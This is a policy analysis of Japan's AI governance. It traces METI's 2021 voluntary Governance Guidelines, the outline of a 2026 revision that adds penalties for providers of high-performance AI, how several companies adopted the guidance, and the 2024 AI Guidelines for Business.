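The AI Promotion Act continues the 2021 position of METI's group on binding rules. It applies across sectors but sets no enforceable requirements for AI systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* calls it a "fundamental law", meaning one that sets principles and national policy rather than detailed rules for companies. Unlike in 2021, the government now has a statutory basis for making inquiries and an obligation to review the law. Naoto Ikegai and Shinnosuke Fukuoka, both members of the group that wrote the January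 2021 report, also sat on the government's AI panel in December 2025, according to the minutes of its third meeting.

### The move towards penalties in 2026

The power to make inquiries soon proved weak. A Cabinet Office working group, which began reviewing the Act on 28 October 2026, reported that some companies, which it did not name, had not cooperated with government investigations. The news article *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the outline the group produced on 18 November.

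Under the outline, providers of high-performance AI would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The state could demand information, make recommendations and issue orders. The duties would apply to AI that could play a central role in serious harm, such as cyberattacks or terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, and to foreign services with a certain level of use in Japan. A company would face penalties only if it failed to report or disobeyed an order, so failing to take safety measures would not be punished immediately.

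The working group kept much of the 2021 reasoning. It still considered a cross-sector law on AI risks in general "not appropriate" and left most problems to existing laws and guidelines. But the government no longer accepts the 2021 conclusion for the most capable systems. The working group's proposal would impose enforceable duties regardless of the sector in which a company uses AI. It would also select systems partly by capability, whereas METI's group wanted lawmakers to define mandatory rules by use.

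Companies no longer agree on the question either. The working group heard from six of them on 11 November. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary said that voluntary efforts by developers were insufficient, and supported clear rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models. Google advised against a rigid approach and against duties that apply before a system's release. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted the rules to cover foreign providers so that domestic companies would not bear the burden alone.

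On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill along these lines (Jiji Press, *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, 2026). The proposed maximum penalties are a fine of 100 million yen for businesses and a year in prison for individuals (Faisal, *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, 2026). The government intends to finalize the bill soon and submit it to the Diet. It is also still trying to remove rules that slow the adoption of AI. A government council has begun work on recommendations for this, due around May 2027 (News On Japan, *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*, 2026).

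## The recommended alternative: voluntary guidance built around goals

The expert group proposed an intermediate guideline instead of binding cross-sector rules. This non-binding guidance would connect the Social Principles with each company's own procedures. METI put the proposal into practice with the Governance Guidelines.

### Why the group wanted an intermediate guideline

A company can't tell from a goal such as fairness which department should do what. According to METI's Ver. 1.1 report, members of an industry group that promotes AI business tried to write the AI principles into their in-house rules and concluded that they needed practical guidance to link the two.

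Existing AI guidelines were often organized by principle, which made them hard to fit into corporate governance. They also gave too little help with assessing risk. A company new to AI might feel obliged to address every item, or overestimate the danger and hold back from using AI.

The group wanted the new guideline to be non-binding because a binding one might harm innovation, though it gave no example of such harm at this point in the argument. Some of those it consulted feared that companies would have to treat even a voluntary list as an obligation in practice, which would add administrative costs.

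The group also worried that companies would ignore the guideline. Both fears are reasonable, but they apply to different companies. A small supplier has little choice if a large customer insists that it follow the guideline, while a company whose users can't tell that it uses AI has little reason to comply. Pressure to comply would then depend more on bargaining power than on the risk to the public.

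### What the guideline had to do

The group set these requirements:

- It should not assume a particular level of experience with AI or apply in the same way to every company.
- It should leave leading companies free to try something new.
- It should help companies manage AI risk better.
- It should serve as a benchmark of trustworthiness when companies do business with each other.
- It should include good examples for companies that have just started using AI.
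- It should make it easier to explain AI to consumers.

Members also advised against a checklist. They reasoned that having an AI policy doesn't by itself change what a company does, so the guideline should help companies build processes and organizations.

The benchmark is hard to reconcile with the first requirement, because a buyer comparing two suppliers needs a common measure, and guidance that each company adapts to its own situation doesn't provide one.

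The group's outline had three parts. The first was a foundation of awareness and AI literacy throughout the company. The second covered developing or introducing AI, which requires principles, a management framework, a risk management process and a way to escalate problems to senior staff. The third covered operation, including monitoring, internal audits, outside evaluation and relations with stakeholders.

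### Several companies behind one system

The group cited Takashi Matsumoto and Arisa Ema, who contrasted Japanese companies with ones like Google and Facebook. A company that controls every stage, from supplying the data to running the service, can choose the best way to deal with each risk. In Japan, different companies often supply the data, the model and the service, so they have to agree on who does what.

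Customers sometimes asked developers to guarantee or quantify the quality of an AI system. Doing so is difficult when nobody can fully explain how the system reaches its results. METI's existing guidelines on AI contracts did not explicitly cover quality. The group wanted companies to accept that trust also depends on corporate governance and dialogue between the parties.

The group also heard that it would be too harsh to hold a developer to the same requirements as the company that deals with the public. A developer can deliver exactly what its customer ordered and still be unable to prevent misuse. This is a good argument for dividing duties between the two, but it doesn't show that the duties must be voluntary.

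### How the Governance Guidelines work

METI's *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles Ver. 1.0* (2021) contains 21 action targets that every company should pursue if its AI could have a certain level of negative impact on society. Hypothetical practice examples show how different companies might meet these targets. An appendix lists questions for finding gaps between a company's goals and its actual systems. Companies may adapt the examples and questions or choose not to use them.

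The targets form a cycle that METI calls "agile governance". A company analyses its situation and the risks, sets goals, designs a management system, puts it into operation, evaluates it and then repeats the analysis.

In its practice examples for setting goals, METI avoided a single standard. One hypothetical company new to AI uses it only where the possible harm is minor, so it sets no goals and records why. Another newcomer has riskier applications and adopts the Social Principles unchanged. An experienced company writes and publishes its own goals.

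Several targets are optional for a company that can explain its decision not to follow them. This is closer to the old "comply or explain" than to the "comply and explain" of the *Governance Innovation* report, under which every company had to reach the goal.

### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company develops and operates software that ranks job applicants. The case is invented, but the procedure comes from the guidelines.

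1. The company looks for past incidents with similar software and finds out how the public regards such systems. It decides that the possible harm is not minor.
2. It considers writing its own AI policy but adopts the Social Principles, including fairness, as its goals.
3. It compares the software with those goals, and people from outside the project take part. The appendix prompts them to ask whether similar systems have reproduced or amplified discrimination, and whether the developer has chosen a measure of fairness and an acceptable range. They find that the software favours men because it gives weight to doctorates, which in Japan mostly men hold.
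4. It judges whether the harm is acceptable, considering its severity, scope and frequency. Under the guidelines, a gap alone is no reason to stop development, but the company must reconsider the design if the harm is unacceptable.
5. It changes the data. The appendix suggests avoiding data that could entrench discrimination, even if the result reflects the real world less accurately. It also suggests a warning when results fall outside the acceptable range, and a way for people to intervene.

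DataRobot Japan, which supplies AI software, described a real case of the doctorate problem to the expert group in November 2021, according to minutes in a March 2022 study that the consultancy Mizuho Research & Technologies prepared for METI. DataRobot replaced "doctorate" with "four-year university graduate" so that the model could not infer an applicant's sex. It acknowledged that putting fairness first makes predictions less accurate.

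The company would then keep records, have someone independent check the management system, and repeat the analysis in due course.

The procedure's main strength is that it brings in people who didn't build the software. Its weakness is that the company chooses how to measure fairness, what range is acceptable, and whether to tolerate any remaining harm. A company that sets a wide range may find no gap. Rejected applicants have no guaranteed say, because the guidelines only ask companies to consider seeking outside opinions.

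### Incentives to follow voluntary guidance

The METI report acknowledges that companies may not have "sufficient incentive" to follow a voluntary guideline, which may therefore fall short of expectations. It suggests publicizing the guideline's business value, or giving companies that respect the AI principles extra points when they bid for government AI contracts. It also suggests a survey to monitor whether companies use the guideline and, if they don't, to ask why.

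In July 2021, one member of the group called procurement points very effective. Another wanted a link to the Corporate Governance Code, because companies must report on the code and so take it seriously. A third warned that large companies might force all the targets on smaller ones.

Procurement can give guidance more force. In Canada, when the government buys an automated decision system, its duties under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making extend to the supplier. But this reaches only companies that sell to the government, and the criteria have to be usable. The Mizuho study for METI describes British trials of the World Economic Forum's procurement guidelines, in which some suppliers found the ethical standards general and vague and questioned who would carry out audits.

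At a meeting in March 2023, officials said they were still studying both procurement requirements and a link to the Corporate Governance Code, according to the minutes in Mizuho's next study for METI.

### The 2021 consultation on the guidelines

METI consulted the public on the Governance Guidelines from 9 July to 15 September 2021 and received 12 submissions. Business groups mostly liked the design. In their *Comments on METI's "Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles"* (2021), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the U.S.-Japan Business Council welcomed a voluntary approach because, they said, companies are often better placed to assess their own risks. They asked METI to divide roles more finely to account for researchers and open-source developers.

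JEITA also supported the guidelines in its 14 September letter to METI, but it doubted that soft law would be enough to shape what companies do. Japanese companies that sell in Europe and the United States must obey binding law there, so JEITA feared that foreign rules would in effect replace Japan's guidance. It asked for incentives, standardization and help for small companies. It also warned that customers with more bargaining power could push risks onto subcontracted developers, even where the customer had chosen the data and the use. METI replied that its practice examples already mentioned the responsibilities of the companies that operate AI.

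The commenter who wanted METI to say that parts of the guidelines might become binding suggested changing "not legally binding" to "not legally binding at present", but the revised guidelines kept the original wording. The commenter also asked for a third party to monitor companies and for certification based on their efforts. METI didn't respond to these requests in its published replies.

A similar demand had come up in the earlier consultation on the interim report. One commenter told METI that without concrete indicators, a company could not know whether it had achieved the AI principles or even come closer to them.

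METI's replies of January 2022 gave few such indicators. Commenters asked when a negative impact counts as "minor", which areas are "socially sensitive" and what kind of damage makes an event an "incident". METI left each company to judge what is minor. It said that the guidelines did not analyse how sensitive individual areas are because they were cross-sectoral. It answered the question about incidents by saying that the guidelines weren't binding and were meant only to draw attention to such possibilities. Vague terms are less harmful in voluntary guidance than in a law with penalties, but they make certification harder because an assessor needs to know what to check.

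The consultation did produce some changes. METI's *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles Ver. 1.1* (2022) has the same structure as the first version but clarifies that it is for those who develop or operate AI as a business. METI also added non-governmental organizations and labour unions to the stakeholders whose opinions companies should consider seeking, and it added a reference to fair competition when companies share information.

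### Compensation for victims

The expert group left open how people harmed by AI would get compensation. Japanese tort law generally requires a victim to show negligence, which is difficult if nobody knows whose negligence caused the damage. The Product Liability Act makes the victim's task easier but covers only some cases. Under either law, a victim may get nothing if the provider has no money. The METI report takes this analysis from the *Governance Innovation* study and calls for more discussion of whether the solution should apply to all AI or vary by field and use.

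The division of work that justified flexible guidance makes this problem worse, because the data provider, developer and operator may each blame the others for a victim's harm. The guidelines recommend that companies consider preparing response plans that clarify legal responsibility and include relief measures, but they give victims no new right. At the July 2021 meeting, one member argued that society would not accept AI without some way to help harmed consumers. In March 2023 the group again heard that the arrangements were inadequate, according to the minutes in the study for METI.

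### Evidence that companies used the guidelines

The most detailed accounts are in Boston Consulting Group's *令和5年度 デジタル取引環境整備事業 (AIガバナンスのルールに関する調査研究及び検討会運営)* (2024), a study for METI that describes the practices of four large technology groups.

| Company | What it had before the guidelines | How it used them |
|---|---|---|
| NEC | AI and human rights policy, 2019 | Rates itself on all 21 action targets, using its own five-level scale |
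| Panasonic | AI ethics committee, 2019 | Based the first version of its ethics check largely on them |
| Toshiba | No earlier AI policy mentioned | Consulted them when building its AI governance from 2022 |
| Fujitsu | AI commitment, 2019 | Drew on METI's and other guidelines for a method of assessing ethical impact |

These companies put the guidelines into practice. Panasonic's system generates a checklist suited to each product, and the company's ethics committee analyses the results. NEC uses its ratings to decide what to do next and to track progress. Its rating scale also provides a measure of how far a company has got, which the guidelines lack, though other companies may not use the same scale.

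The accounts are much weaker evidence that the guidelines changed behaviour. Boston Consulting Group and the ministries chose companies that were already working on AI governance, and the descriptions seem to be largely the companies' own. Three of the four had begun this work by 2019. METI had also interviewed NEC, Panasonic and Fujitsu while preparing the guidelines, and an NEC manager sat on the working group that drafted them. Toshiba provides the best evidence of influence because its programme started afterwards. The company reports better AI literacy and more awareness of risk across the group, but gives no figures.

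None of these accounts isolates the effect of the guidelines. Doing so would require comparing companies that used them with similar companies that didn't, or at least measuring results before and after their use. Mizuho interviewed large Japanese companies about their AI governance for the 2023 study, but the results remain unpublished.

The discussions in that study for METI suggest that many companies still wanted something firmer. In December 2022 the group heard that companies were asking for clearer procedures and rules, partly because they could not picture the consequences of not complying. The following March, one participant said that designing a suitable system was a heavy burden for companies and that minimum standards in hard law might reduce it. The usual argument is the opposite, that voluntary guidance is less of a burden. Another participant thought fixed rules would be very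 difficult for start-ups with few resources. But flexible guidelines may also be hardest on small companies, because large ones can pay specialists to interpret them.

### The AI Guidelines for Business

In April 2024, METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications replaced the Governance Guidelines with the AI Guidelines for Business, which combined them with the communications ministry's guidelines on developing AI (2017) and using it (2019). One commenter had complained in 2021 that several ministries were publishing AI documents and that it was unclear how the documents were related.

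The new guidelines keep much of the 2021 design. They are based on the Social Principles, rely on voluntary action by companies and, according to Boston Consulting Group, build partly on METI's Governance Guidelines. Toshiya Watanabe again chaired METI's expert panel, and seven of its 18 members, including Watanabe, had served on the group behind the Ver. 1.1 report. Experts still thought companies needed more encouragement to use the guidance, so the ministries added accounts of real companies, including the four above.

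In 2021 JEITA asked for targets for users as well, since users often decide where and how a system operates. METI declined, but the 2024 guidelines address businesses that use AI as well as those that develop or provide it. Opposition to checklists also seems to have softened, since the drafting group discussed one in December 2023. Companies such as Panasonic were already using checklists, and one that varies with the product avoids much of what the expert group had disliked.

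Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, was a main reason for the revision. The 2021 gap assessment is hard to apply to it, because the assessment includes checking whether developer and operator have the same application in mind. The developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee every application, so more of the assessment falls to companies that build or use services based on the model. Industry groups can fill in some of the detail. In January 2024, for example, the Japan Digital Health Alliance published a guide and checklist for healthcare companies that offer services based on generative AI.

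The ministries updated the guidelines in March 2025 (Ver. 1.1) and March 2026 (Ver. 1.2). By then developers were also selling AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The 2021 definition of an AI system already covered them, since METI had told a commenter that the degree of autonomy did not affect its scope. The 2021 questions about human control, such as whether people can take back control or stop the system, also apply to agents. But a company will find them harder to answer satisfactorily when an agent can take many actions before anyone looks at the log.
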